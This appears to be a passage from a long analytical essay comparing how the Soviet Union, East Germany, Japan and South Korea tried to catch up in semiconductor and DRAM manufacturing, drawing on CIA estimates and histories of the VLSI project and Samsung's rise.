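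Materials were another weak point, and the clearest evidence comes from a factory that made plated-wire memory rather than chips. This type of memory stores bits in a magnetic film on fine wires. The Soviet Union bought the complete factory from a Japanese firm in the 1970s. The firm handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976, with enough documentation to build duplicates, and abandoned the product that same year. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year, or 180 million over 18 months, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, about 4% of its capacity. Any new plant starts slowly, but 4% is very low for one with the right machines and instructions. The CIA attributed the low output to poor-quality Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment.

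The armed forces, the industry's most important customer, compensated for the lag without doing much to shorten it. Soviet designers put new chips into weapons while the chips were still in prototype production, whereas American designers usually waited for full production. This got modern parts into missiles sooner, but the CIA thought it also left less freedom to improve circuits and processes afterwards and limited the chips' use in industry.

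Secrecy kept groups from learning what others had already done, so institutes duplicated each other's work. For example, Staros's bureau, which had more than 800 employees, was called Post Office Box 155. Design institutes and factories also coordinated badly, and engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to fit what the factory could make. Zelenograd sensibly paired institutes with plants, but only through the experimental stage. The big factories had different managers, who earned bonuses by meeting quotas and preferred long runs of an unchanged product. Fryazino made the same SN-51 copies for 22 years, which fits that preference.

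In 1987 the CIA passed on an estimate that the Soviet chip industry would produce more than ten times as much in its existing buildings if it used American processes and equipment, so floor space was not what limited output.

### Did copying cause the lag?

People often explain the Soviet failure by saying that a country that copies can never catch up, and this is partly true. Nobody can start copying a chip before it exists, so if a copy takes D years, the copier's lag cannot fall below D. The CIA estimated in 1987 that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production, so copying alone could account for most of the three-to-five-year lag in memory.

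The time needed to copy a chip sets only a minimum for the lag. If every copy takes three years, the copier moves as fast as the leader and stays three years behind. The lag grows only if each copy takes longer than the one before. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected newer chips to require more time and better equipment to copy, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complex processing.

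Malashevich and Malashevich say that Soviet engineers in Zelenograd sometimes copied a Western chip, sometimes designed their own circuit to do the same job, and sometimes started from scratch. If Angstrem really released a 64K chip in the same year as Intel, it can hardly have copied Intel's.

Japan and South Korea also began with other countries' technology and went on to lead the world in memory chips, which is the best argument against the explanation, but they copied under better conditions. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, distinguishes a product from the know-how to design, build and maintain it, and argues that buying the product seldom brings the know-how. People pass on know-how through contact, and the Soviet Union restricted its citizens' travel. Goodman found that in the late 1950s and early 1960s Soviet engineers took longer to build their equivalents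 of Western computers than the West had taken to build the originals. The same happened later with the IBM System/360, a family of large computers that the Soviet Union decided to imitate in 1967. It did not display most of its versions until 1973, and the CIA noted that the imitation took longer than IBM's own development.

Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, went further and argued that the Soviet Union's internal obstacles "dwarf" the effects of the strictest embargo the West could devise. That claim applies to industries where Soviet skills were weak. Gustafson thought that Soviet engineers in high-priority sectors, mainly military ones, learned well from foreign technology, and that export controls were worth having there. Chipmaking had military priority but weak factories, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. The study also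 found that, in general, an industry gets more out of foreign technology when it is already capable. This would help explain why the same imported machine was less useful in a Soviet plant than in a Japanese one.

It is hard to tell how much the embargo and the planned economy each contributed to the lag, because the Soviet Union had both the whole time. The closest thing to a test is the Yerevan factory, where production failed even though the buyer got the tools and the documents. This suggests that the domestic economy was the bigger problem, although it is only one plant and its product was becoming obsolete. The Soviet figures are probably too pessimistic for a country under embargo that has competing firms and a large civilian market.

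### The last years, to 1991

The CIA predicted in 1985 that the Soviet Union would not put a 256K memory chip into production until the late 1980s. The Soviet Union had begun initial series production by September 1987, about three years after the United States and Japan, so the prediction was roughly right.

Evidence for the years after that is thinner. An Asia Times commentary on Russia's chip industry puts the Soviet Union seven to ten years behind the United States by the late 1980s, compared with the CIA's estimate of three to four years in 1987. A collapse in Soviet progress can't explain most of the difference, because a lag can grow by at most one year per year, even if the follower stops completely. The commentary must be using a broader measure. The CIA's three to five years for memory, plus "at least several more" for production and quality, adds up to a similar figure. If the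 lag in series production was three to four years in 1987 and Soviet progress then stopped altogether, the lag would have reached seven or eight years by the end of 1991.

The Soviet Union dissolved 29 years after the decree of August 1962 without reaching volume production at a competitive yield. Statisticians would call this case censored, because observation stopped before the event occurred. It shows that catching up under Soviet conditions would have taken at least 29 years, but it sets no upper limit.

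### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany was under the same embargo and had a much smaller economy. It depended on exports of machinery, and outdated electronics were making its machines harder to sell. In 1977 the party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin. The government responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending.

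East German chip factories started with poor equipment. East Germany was one of the few Eastern bloc countries that claimed to build relatively advanced chipmaking machines, but in 1974 the CIA doubted that many were in use, because the country was trying to buy the same items abroad. Some of its furnaces worked so badly that a plant had shut them down, and its mask aligners were a main cause of low yields.

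In 1986 the East German government commissioned a one-megabit memory chip, the U61000, from a research centre in Dresden and the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena. On 12 September 1988 the developers presented it to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's catalogue entry for the chip, *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, staff had swapped the original part for a similar one shortly before the ceremony.

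Toshiba had been mass-producing a one-megabit chip for two years by then, but that gap understates East Germany's lag because East Germany had only a sample. The CIA knew of one-megabit prototypes in the United States or Japan by November 1984, so the lag between samples was at least four years. A fall from nine years to four would be real progress if the nine-year figure also compared samples.

The Dresden centre made the chip only in small quantities, and Marotz puts the cost per piece at 100 times that of the Western equivalent. Inexperience alone could account for this gap. If cost falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative output, a hundredfold difference corresponds to about 14 doublings, or a cumulative output some 16,000 times smaller. Toshiba was already developing a four-megabit chip when Honecker received the Dresden chip. East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990, thirteen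 years after the warning to the Central Committee and two years after the ceremony.

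## Japan: from licensed technology to the lead in memory chips

Japanese firms never held more than about 5% of the market for the first generation of DRAM chips, in the early 1970s. By 1981 they were outselling American firms in the newest generation. Like the Soviet Union, Japan started from American technology, but its companies could license that technology, buy American machines openly and sell their chips to American computer makers.

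### Licences and a protected home market

AT&T, the American telephone company whose laboratory invented the transistor, licensed its patents widely and invited other firms to visit. Japanese companies did well with transistors for consumer products, according to Langlois and Steinmueller in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. But they were slow to switch from germanium to silicon, and when they turned to integrated circuits in the late 1960s, they could not compete with Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor.

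From 1965 to 1972 the Japanese government kept foreign chipmakers from setting up there, supported the licensing of foreign technology, and had the telephone company NTT buy from domestic suppliers. American firms had built factories in Europe and taken much of the market, but since they could not do the same in Japan, licensing their technology to future competitors was one of the few ways to earn money from it there. The National Academies' *Science, Technology, and Innovation in Japan* describes a deliberate effort by government and industry to get foreign technology cheaply and spread it among Japanese firms. Japan lifted the restrictions in the mid-1970s, shortly before its firms were ready to compete abroad.

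Japan had almost no military demand for chips, but calculators took nearly half of the chips sold there in the early 1970s, which gave firms a reason to produce in volume. Portable calculators had to use little power, so Japanese firms learned to make CMOS circuits, which pair two types of transistor to reduce the current they draw. American firms preferred NMOS, which was simpler and initially cheaper, for their early DRAMs. By 1983–84 CMOS had become the cheaper of the two, and American firms had to catch up in it. NTT wanted very reliable memory chips for its telephone exchanges, which also pushed its suppliers towards DRAM.

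Japan's chip industry was still small in the mid-1970s. Its output in 1974 was worth about $560 million, compared with $2.1 billion for American shipments. In 1973 Japan's chip imports were worth almost 13 times its exports, according to trade figures in Hart (1987), *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*. Japan became a net exporter of chips in 1979.

### From 1K to 64K

Intel brought out its 1K DRAM, the 1103, in 1970. Japan's NEC had a 1K chip in 1971, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Manufacturers in Japan enter the DRAM market and integration densities are improved*. Hitachi took until 1973, a delay that Makimoto, a manager there, puts at three years in the museum's *World Top Position in DRAM*.

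The lag at 4K is harder to measure in years because the museum describes it in terms of design. Texas Instruments had shrunk the memory cell from three transistors to one, and another American firm, Mostek, had fitted the chip into a package with 16 pins instead of 22. Rival American designs were incompatible with each other, and Hitachi tried to follow them as they appeared, which spread its engineers thin across six series of 4K chips.

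Hitachi planned its 16K chip more carefully, and it was making more than 100,000 a month by mid-1978. Mostek had begun commercial production in 1977, and worldwide shipments reached a million that year, so Hitachi was about a year behind in volume. When demand jumped in 1978, American firms could not meet it, because a recession had made them put off building 16K capacity and the three leading producers had run into manufacturing problems. This gave Japanese firms an opening, and by mid-1979 they had 42% of the 16K market.

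Hitachi started its 64K project in July 1978, finished development in May 1979 and began commercial production in 1980. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) lists Hitachi as the first commercial producer of that generation. The lead was narrow, since the Soviet history by Malashevich and Malashevich dates Intel's 64K release to 1979. But the Japanese firms had chosen a conservative design that scaled down a process they already knew, while American firms insisted on new designs and new processes at the same time. Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor had trouble producing their 64K chips, and the Japanese firms used that time to lower their costs.

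The table combines Chuma and Hashimoto's production dates with market shares from Langlois and Steinmueller. The shares leave out chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use.

| DRAM generation | First commercial production | Japan's lag | Japan's peak market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | Intel, 1971 | up to 1 year (NEC), 2–3 years (Hitachi) | 5% |
| 4K | Texas Instruments, 1975 | behind in design, years uncertain | 17% |
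| 16K | Mostek, 1977 | about 1 year (Hitachi, by volume) | 41% |
| 64K | Hitachi, 1980 | none | 71% |
| 256K | Fujitsu, 1983 | none | 92% |
| 1M | Toshiba, 1986 | none | 96% |
| 4M | Hitachi, 1989 | none | 98% |

NEC released its early 1K memory chip within a year of Intel's, but Japan got only 5% of the market, so the date of a first product can be a poor indicator of market share.

Hitachi was three years behind the leader in 1973 and level with it in 1980. It therefore covered ten years of the leader's progress in seven years, which gives an r of about 1.43. That is much faster than SMIC's recent pace. But the estimate is based on two dates, and some of the gain came from American firms slowing down at the 16K generation of memory chips.

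### The VLSI project

The best-known part of Japan's rise is the VLSI project, a research programme that ran from 1976 to 1980. It was named after very large-scale integration, the industry's term for the next generation of dense chips. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, reconstructed the project from interviews and internal records. Japanese politicians had heard that IBM was planning a new computer built on such chips, possibly for 1978. In 1975 leaders of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for the country's computer makers to develop the technology together. The companies disliked the idea, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had to carry it out, was sceptical too. In 1971 MITI had grouped six computer makers into three pairs, and even the paired firms had hardly cooperated.

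Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined the project. Matsushita and NTT were not members, though some later accounts include one or the other. NTT had a separate project, which cost about ¥40 billion between 1975 and 1981. The five firms argued for half a year about where to put the joint laboratory and settled on a wing of an NEC research centre in Kawasaki. About 100 researchers worked there, most of them on loan from the companies. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory, ran it and picked the staff himself.

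According to Langlois and Steinmueller, the budget was ¥73.7 billion (about $330 million), of which ¥29.1 billion was government subsidy. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* puts the government's contribution at $300 million, which is closer to the whole budget. Sakakibara describes the government's share as interest-free loans that the companies had to repay. If the companies did repay them, they gained only the interest they saved.

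Only 15–20% of the budget, or roughly $50 million to $65 million over four years, went to the joint laboratory. It worked on basic problems that all five firms shared, such as printing lines finer than a micrometre, growing purer silicon crystals and testing dense chips. The rest paid for research in the companies' own laboratories on applying the technology to products. These laboratories were divided into two groups, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba. Sakakibara found that members of each group exchanged little information, because their laboratories were scattered among the companies.

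The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications. Researchers at the joint laboratory filed about half of them with a fifth or less of the money, although patents are a poor measure of value. Inventors from more than one company were listed on 16% of the applications. Tarui said Japan had caught up with IBM and probably passed it in electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a beam of electrons instead of light.

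That achievement mattered less than people expected. Much of the research went into electron beams and X-rays, but factories kept printing chips with light. The project probably did more for the chip industry by building up its suppliers. About fifty other companies, including Canon, helped the joint laboratory make experimental machines. Sakakibara cites an estimate that the project spent a quarter to a third of its funds on American manufacturing and test equipment. Hart writes that engineers took such machines apart to learn how to improve them and have Japanese firms build them. The import share of Japan's chipmaking equipment purchases fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. Nikon and Canon soon became major makers of steppers.

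### How Japanese chips won customers

Quality was a large part of the appeal of Japanese memory chips. Langlois and Steinmueller estimate that in the early 1980s Japanese chips had between a tenth and half the defect rate of American ones. In March 1980 Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips for its computers, announced that Japanese 16K chips passed its incoming inspection more often than American ones and lasted longer. One bad chip among the many in a computer can make the machine fail, so a more reliable chip could save a buyer money even at the same price.

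IBM, the largest customer, launched a project with Hitachi in June 1979 for a memory part made of two stacked 16K chips. Hitachi prepared thousands of samples, and IBM tested them for more than six months before approving the part in January 1981, 19 months after the project began. IBM forecast that it would need 4 million pieces in the first year and 10 million in the second. With two chips in each piece, the first year would require 8 million chips, almost seven times what Hitachi had been making per year in mid-1978.

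Yield differs from the defect rate that customers see, because a factory can throw away most of its output and still ship only good chips. Japanese firms also had higher yields. American government figures put their yields at 75% in 1986, compared with 60% for American firms, so a Japanese factory got a quarter more good chips from the same number on a wafer. By 1991 American firms had narrowed the gap, with yields of 84% compared with 93% for Japanese firms. These figures date from after Japan had taken the lead, so they can't show how large its advantage was in 1980.

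Part of the yield came from design. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* explains that Japanese manufacturers put spare memory cells on their 256K chips. When a cell was faulty, the factory connected a spare in its place and could sell a chip it would otherwise have scrapped.

### Paying for factories in bad years

DRAM prices swing sharply. By Hart's figures, a 256K chip sold for $38 in January 1984 and $2.10 two years later. A firm that stops building factories in a slump has too few when demand returns, as happened to American firms with the 16K chip.

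Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large companies that could pay for new factories with earnings from their other businesses. Chip sales to outside customers made up less than 20% of revenue at NEC and less than 10% at the other big Japanese producers, compared with over 65% at Intel and over 80% at National Semiconductor and Mostek. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, adds that many Japanese firms were affiliated with a large bank that could own shares in them, which American law prohibited. Irwin thinks these ties probably helped the firms survive slumps.

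The market for memory chips shrank by 60% in the slump of 1985. Japanese firms had losses and layoffs much like those of their American competitors, but they stayed in the business. All the American companies that sold DRAMs to others withdrew, except Texas Instruments and Micron. Intel, which had created the market, left in 1985.

### What the market shares measure

Published figures for Japan's success seem to disagree because they cover different markets. *Fortune* magazine put the Japanese share of 64K memory chip sales in 1981 at 69.5%. Makimoto quotes this as a share of sales by Japanese and American manufacturers, while Hart, citing the same article, applies it to the open market in the United States. The magazine's breakdown is also inconsistent, since it gave American firms 30.5% in total but gave Motorola 20% and Texas Instruments 17%, which add up to 37%. The 69.5% figure is still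 plausible, because Langlois and Steinmueller report a peak Japanese share of 71% for the same generation of chips.

Irwin's figures cover all generations of DRAM. The American share fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, and Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. In 1981 Japan led in the new 64K chip but not necessarily in DRAM as a whole, since shipments of the older 16K chip did not peak until 1982. A chronology in Irwin's longer account, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, dates Japan's domination of the whole DRAM market to 1982–83.

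Other figures are more extreme because they cover only part of the market. The Cato Institute puts the American share at 5% in 1986, counting only the American market and only firms that make chips for sale to others. Hart's figure of over 90% for Japan that year covers only 256K chips.

Japan's share of all integrated circuits rose from 20% in 1978 to 47% in 1989, while the American share fell from 74% to 45%. These shares include chips that IBM and other companies made for their own use. Without those chips, Japan had 54% in 1989 and the United States 38%. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* dates Japan's lead in the overall chip market to 1986.

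### Four years or twenty-one

The table gives three catch-up times for Japan, measured from the start of the licensing policy in 1965, NEC's first DRAM in 1971 and the start of the VLSI project in 1976.

| Finish line | From the licensing policy (1965) | From the first DRAM (1971) | From the VLSI project (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to produce a new generation (64K, 1980) | 15 years | 9 years | 4 years |
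| Market lead in the newest DRAM (1981) | 16 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Market lead in all DRAM (1982–83) | 17–18 years | 11–12 years | 6–7 years |
| Market lead in all chips (1986) | 21 years | 15 years | 10 years |

The four- and five-year figures are the most misleading for a forecaster, though they are also the most tempting because a country can start a national project at any time. When the VLSI project began, its member firms had been making integrated circuits for years, and soon afterwards Hitachi was only about a year behind in volume production of 16K chips. For a country that still has to build a chip industry, the 15 to 18 years from the licensing policy are a better guide, though even Japan in 1965 already had large electronics firms that made transistors.

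Japan still relied on foreign tools to make chips in this period. In 1980 it imported half of its chipmaking equipment.

### Planning, company money or American mistakes

Hart calls the VLSI project crucial, arguing that it saved each firm millions of dollars in research and encouraged the firms to invest. Their spending on new plant and equipment rose from $116 million in 1977 to $420 million in 1979. Irwin calls MITI's role "wholly exaggerated" and points instead to finance and the problems of American firms. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, writes that early studies credited MITI, while later ones stress the banks.

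The project was small, which supports Irwin's view. The government put about $130 million into it over four years, while the industry spent almost $750 million on factories and equipment in three. Total spending on the project averaged $72 million a year by Sakakibara's figures, and the chairman of Texas Instruments said his company alone spent that much on research. Matsushita, which got none of the project's money, announced a one-megabit chip while the project was still aiming for 256K, and the planners had to raise their target.

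But most of the subsidy went to the companies' own laboratories, where its effect is hard to separate from that of company money. Hitachi developed its 64K chip as an internal priority in the middle of the VLSI project. Sakakibara also argues reasonably that the joint laboratory was more useful than one would expect from its budget, because it let researchers from rival firms compare what they knew about new techniques before any of them had a product to protect.

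Western Europe also had large, diversified electronics companies, and its governments subsidised computer makers and promoted mergers. Later Siemens and Philips ran a joint chip programme that cost DM5 billion. Yet Europe's share of integrated circuits was 6% in 1978 and 7% in 1989, so subsidies and big companies were not enough to catch up. Unlike Europe, Japan had kept out American factories and had a huge consumer electronics industry, and its chipmakers decided early that they had to sell abroad. The protected market of the 1960s therefore seems more important than the research project of the 1970s, but Europe and Japan differed in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

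American decisions also affected how quickly the lead changed hands. American firms delayed investment in the 16K chip, made the 64K chip harder than it needed to be, and stayed with NMOS too long. Irwin also cites high borrowing costs and the strong dollar of the early 1980s. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that Japan succeeded because its firms' abilities suited the circumstances of the time, not because its system was generally superior. If they are right, another country could copy Japan's policies without catching up as quickly. Japan probably became a serious competitor through licensing, demand and company investment, and passed the United States as early as 1980 because of American mistakes.

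### Advantages that an embargo removes

An embargoed country would lack much of what Japan used. Japanese firms bought American patents and production machines legally. When the VLSI project began, most of the equipment in their factories was foreign, and they could replace it gradually while still making chips. Soviet plants often had to get such machines through middlemen or build their own.

Japanese chipmakers also had customers abroad. Japan's chip exports rose from ¥22.7 billion in 1976 to ¥183.3 billion in 1980. Foreign orders let the factories produce in larger volumes, and demanding buyers such as IBM showed them where their quality fell short. IBM executives visited Hitachi's assembly plant in Hakodate in February 1980. Hitachi's engineers travelled to American customers and, from 1976–77, attended the meetings where the industry set standards for memory chips. These contacts, which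 Soviet engineers had few opportunities to make, helped Hitachi avoid repeating its confusion over the 4K chip.

A large home market could replace some of the lost export volume, as calculators did for Japan in the early 1970s. Foreign machines would be harder to replace.

### A lead in memory only

Japan's lead did not extend to microprocessors, the logic chips that run a computer's programs. NEC and Hitachi made advanced ones, but American firms still dominated that market in the mid-1980s. DRAM suited Japanese strengths because it was a standard product made by many firms, so those with the best yield and the most capacity had the advantage. Design mattered more for microprocessors, and software written for one company's chips kept customers buying from that company. Microprocessors also typically need more layers than memory chips, and American firms were good at the wiring between layers.

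Few American firms returned to DRAM after the 1986 US-Japan trade agreement. But personal computers with Intel processors and Microsoft software spread quickly from about 1985, which increased demand for the chips that American firms made best. The United States regained the lead in total chip sales in 1993, and Langlois and Steinmueller attribute this mostly to the change in demand.

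## South Korea and Taiwan: catching up with imported tools

In 1993, ten years after deciding to make DRAM, Samsung sold more memory chips than any other company. South Korean firms built only about 8% of the chipmaking equipment the country bought that year. Taiwan also relied on foreign machines and took longer to catch up, but it caught up in logic chips, which are at the centre of AI processors.

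### Samsung before DRAM

American firms began assembling chips in South Korea in the mid-1960s because labour was cheap there. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) calls these plants an enclave because they imported all their equipment, materials and technology and exported everything they made. Samsung entered the business in 1974 by buying a local firm, Korea Semiconductor, according to Asia Economy's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam*. The country made little progress towards advanced chips over the next nine years. *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (Kim, 1997) reports that wafer processing still accounted for only 4.3% of South Korean semiconductor production in 1983; the rest was mostly assembly.

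Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, spent 1982 consulting experts in the United States, Japan and South Korea. According to Okuyama's history of the industry, on the website of the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, he made the final decision to produce DRAM in Tokyo in February 1983. He announced it on 15 March and gave the company a year to finish its first production line for 64K chips. Samsung chose DRAM because the market was large, the design was relatively simple, and Japanese firms had just shown that a latecomer could win in it. It also wanted a more reliable supply of chips for its consumer electronics, since those from Japan often arrived late.

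The government was sceptical. Shin quotes an official who privately expected the project to be Lee's first business failure. The Korea Development Institute, a public research body, argued in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income of more than $10,000 per person and a home market that bought more than half of its output. Only Japan met these conditions in East Asia. The home-market condition turned out to be unnecessary. In 1989 South Korea was already a major DRAM producer and still exported about 90% of its chips.

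### Licences, engineers and a plant in six months

Samsung licensed the technology for 64K and 256K DRAMs from the American firm Micron, and for two other kinds of memory chip from Japan's Sharp. It had a working 64K chip by November 1983, nine months after Lee's decision, and began exporting it to the United States in autumn 1984. According to Moon's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, Samsung built the factory in six months, when two to three years was normal.

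Samsung hired engineers who had the tacit knowledge needed to make chips, because a licence does not supply it. According to The Korea Times (2009), the company lured Korean-born engineers home from the United States, often with government money. One of them was Lee Jong Gil, who had a doctorate from the University of Notre Dame and six years' experience in American electronics firms. Lee, who later ran Samsung's semiconductor research centre, told the Los Angeles Times for *The Asia Boom* that the company had hired "lots of experienced engineers from the United States" for its first 64K chip.

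Samsung also set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, where it could recruit engineers who didn't want to move. For the 256K chip, the parent company developed one version with Micron's help while the subsidiary developed its own. The subsidiary's version went into mass production in July 1985, according to a company history, Samsung (2012). Running two teams cost more, but Samsung would still have had a product if either design had failed.

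Hyundai, another of the chaebol (South Korea's large family-controlled business groups), followed almost the same approach with much worse results. It started in 1983 with its own Silicon Valley outpost, but chose static memory, which is harder to make than DRAM, to avoid competing directly with the Japanese. The outpost's designs failed in mass production. Hyundai then licensed DRAM designs from a small American firm, Vitelic, but its yield on the 256K chip stayed below 30%. A contract to make 256K chips for Texas Instruments from 1986 to 1991 rescued the business, because Hyundai earned money from it and learned the process. The business first made a profit in 1988.

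Companies across the South Korean industry commonly bought technology. Mushkudiani (2000), in *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*, counts 53 technology transfer contracts between 1982 and 1986, 36 of them with American firms and 13 with Japanese firms. In 1994, however, Hyundai's head of semiconductor research complained that American companies were licensing less to South Korea than they once had to Japan, and at higher prices.

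### How the lag shrank

In 1994, Chin Dae-je, a manager in Samsung's memory business, said that Samsung had been about five years behind when it developed its 64K chip, two years behind at one megabit and six months behind at four megabits, and that it was now ahead (The Moscow Times, *Samsung Unveils New Chip*). The table compares his figures with the dates of commercial production, using Chuma and Hashimoto's dates for the leaders up to 4M.

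| DRAM generation | Leader's first production | Samsung's mass production | Lag by these dates | Lag according to Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | Hitachi, 1980 | 1984 | 4 years | about 5 years |
| 256K | Fujitsu, 1983 | 1985 | 2 years | not given |
| 1M | Toshiba, 1986 | 1987 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4M | Hitachi, 1989 | late 1989 | under 1 year | 6 months |
| 16M | Samsung, 1991 | 1991 | none | ahead |

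The two columns agree about as well as one could expect, since the difference between two calendar years can be off by almost a year. Other accounts of the 64K lag range from three years (The Korea Times) to four (Samsung, 2017). Samsung (2017) also gives the gap before that chip as ten years. By production dates, Samsung was four years behind the leaders in 1984 and level with them in 1991. It covered eleven years of their progress in seven, which gives an r of about 1.6, compared with 1.43 for Hitachi in the 1970s.

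Samsung's claims to have been first are less reliable than its manager's account that it was behind. The company history from 2012 calls its 256K chip the industry's first, but then names Intel, Fujitsu and NEC as producers of such chips. It also says the chip came only three months after the 64K one, whereas Kim and Mushkudiani date it to late 1984. Samsung's announcements are also a poor guide to dates because, according to Kim, South Korean officials feared a trade dispute with the United States and persuaded the company to wait a year before announcing the 256K chip.

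IBM was already using one-megabit chips in its mainframes in 1986, according to Tom's Hardware's *40 years ago we entered the megabit memory era*, and the CIA had known of prototypes in 1984. The Korea Times nevertheless credits Samsung with the world's first one-megabit chip, in 1986. IBM and Siemens announced a prototype 64-megabit chip in December 1991, according to Computer History Museum's *What Happened on December 18th*. Samsung says it was the first to complete development of a 64-megabit chip, in August 1992, which can be true only if a prototype doesn't count as complete.

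Samsung probably led with the 256-megabit chip in 1994, but Microprocessor Report records that NEC and Hitachi presented the first one-gigabit chips at a conference in February 1995. Japanese laboratories were still at the frontier two years after Samsung became the largest seller.

### Investing through the slump

Samsung entered the market just before prices collapsed. A 64K chip sold for about $3 in mid-1984 and $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986 the company had lost about 200 billion won, or $250 million, on semiconductors.

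Samsung kept investing anyway. Kim cites a report that its capital investment in chips in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales. The money came from its telecommunications business and from Samsung Electronics, which made consumer goods. Japanese conglomerates had paid for their factories in much the same way, but control in a chaebol was more centralised, so the founder's family could move money and staff between companies without persuading many other people.

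Mushkudiani reports that until 1986 South Korea's chip industry financed only 20% of its investment from its own funds. About 32% came from foreign loans and 48% from domestic loans, and the state still dominated domestic finance. The government therefore had more influence than its early scepticism about Samsung's plan suggests, although cheap credit for the chaebol was a general policy rather than a chip programme.

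Of the four chaebol that tried to make chips in the early 1980s, only Samsung led the world market within a decade. Daewoo scaled back its chip project during the slump. By the time the market recovered in 1986, it had fallen far behind, and it never returned to the top group. Goldstar (later LG) concentrated on chips for its own products and turned to DRAM only in 1989, with technology from Hitachi.

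### The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan

American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, usually below cost. In 1986 the two governments signed a five-year agreement under which Japan would stop the dumping and give foreign chipmakers access to its market. In March 1987 the United States decided Japan was not complying and announced duties on Japanese products containing Japanese chips. Japanese firms then promised to raise prices, which they did by making fewer DRAMs.

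At the same time, American computer makers wanted more chips, and most American DRAM producers had already left the business. The result was a severe shortage of 256K chips. DRAM prices usually fall steeply as a generation ages, but Shin writes that the average price of a 256K chip stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese producers earned an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion extra as a result.

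The agreement did not bind South Korean firms, which could sell as many chips as they could make at the higher price. Samsung was making 256K chips two years after Fujitsu, and in a normal cycle it would have reached full production as the price was collapsing. Instead it earned enough in one year to recover five years of investment, according to a study that Kim cites. Samsung's share of the memory market rose from 1.4% in 1986 to 5.6% in 1988. Hyundai also earned enough to cover its accumulated losses.

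The agreement helped Samsung financially rather than technically. Samsung was already mass-producing one-megabit chips in 1987, so it would have had a competitive product anyway. But its finances were dangerously weak by then, and without the shortage Lee's successors might have had to choose between several more years of losses and giving up. The timing was lucky, and a forecaster who uses South Korea as a precedent should not assume that two leading countries will again restrict supply just when a newcomer needs customers.

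### The state's four-megabit project

The South Korean government began taking a direct part in chip development in October 1986, after Samsung's early success convinced officials that the industry was worth supporting. Chipmakers had asked for a project like Japan's VLSI programme. According to *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* (Joo, 2019), the Korean project was meant to overcome the growing reluctance of American and Japanese firms to share technology, by developing a four-megabit chip with lines 0.8 micrometres wide. A state institute, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), coordinated Samsung, Hyundai, Goldstar and several universities until early 1989. The government paid about $50 million and the companies about $47 million.

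The companies never really did the research jointly. Samsung had started on its own four-megabit chip before joining, took part mainly for the money, and did not want to share what it knew. Each company worked in its own laboratory, and the state gave more subsidised credit to those that met their targets. ETRI's *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower* presents the separate work as a deliberate choice to respect researchers' autonomy, whereas Kim describes it as a failed plan to cooperate.

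Knowledge still spread between the firms, because the committee that regularly assessed each firm's progress included staff from the other two. Hyundai and Goldstar could therefore see how Samsung had solved problems that they were still working on. Kim concludes that Samsung would have developed the chip without the project, though perhaps a little later, and that Hyundai and Goldstar gained more from it.

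The sources disagree about when the chip was developed and how far Samsung was behind. Kim says the project succeeded by February 1988, which put Samsung six months behind the leaders. ETRI dates the success to February 1989, a year behind Japan and the United States, and says work on the production process raised the yield to 20% the following month. Both dates could be right if the first working samples came in 1988 and a process ready for factory use followed in 1989. Samsung began mass production at the end of 1989.

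The project's whole budget, about $97 million, was roughly a quarter of what Samsung invested in DRAM in an average year between 1988 and 1991. A second project, for 16- and 64-megabit chips, brought together 1,400 people, but Kim's interviewees said it was of little use because Hyundai and Goldstar had caught up with Samsung by then. The companies stayed in partly because they feared offending the ministries.

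### How Samsung passed the Japanese firms

Shin argues that Japan and South Korea both overtook a leader that was still advancing by working on two generations of chips at once. Samsung developed its 4M and 16M chips at almost the same time, to catch up with the first and compete for first place with the second. This takes a lot of money. Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM from 1988 to 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese spender.

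Samsung also took two technical risks. The first was moving from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, which only IBM had done. By Samsung's figures, a factory for the larger wafers cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but was 1.8 times as productive, so the investment needed for the same output fell by 22% (1.4/1.8 = 0.78). Samsung's dependence on foreign machines was no handicap here, because the industry was in a recession and toolmakers offered discounts to anyone who would try their new machines. The discounts cut the factor of 1.4 to 1.2 and raised the saving to 33%.

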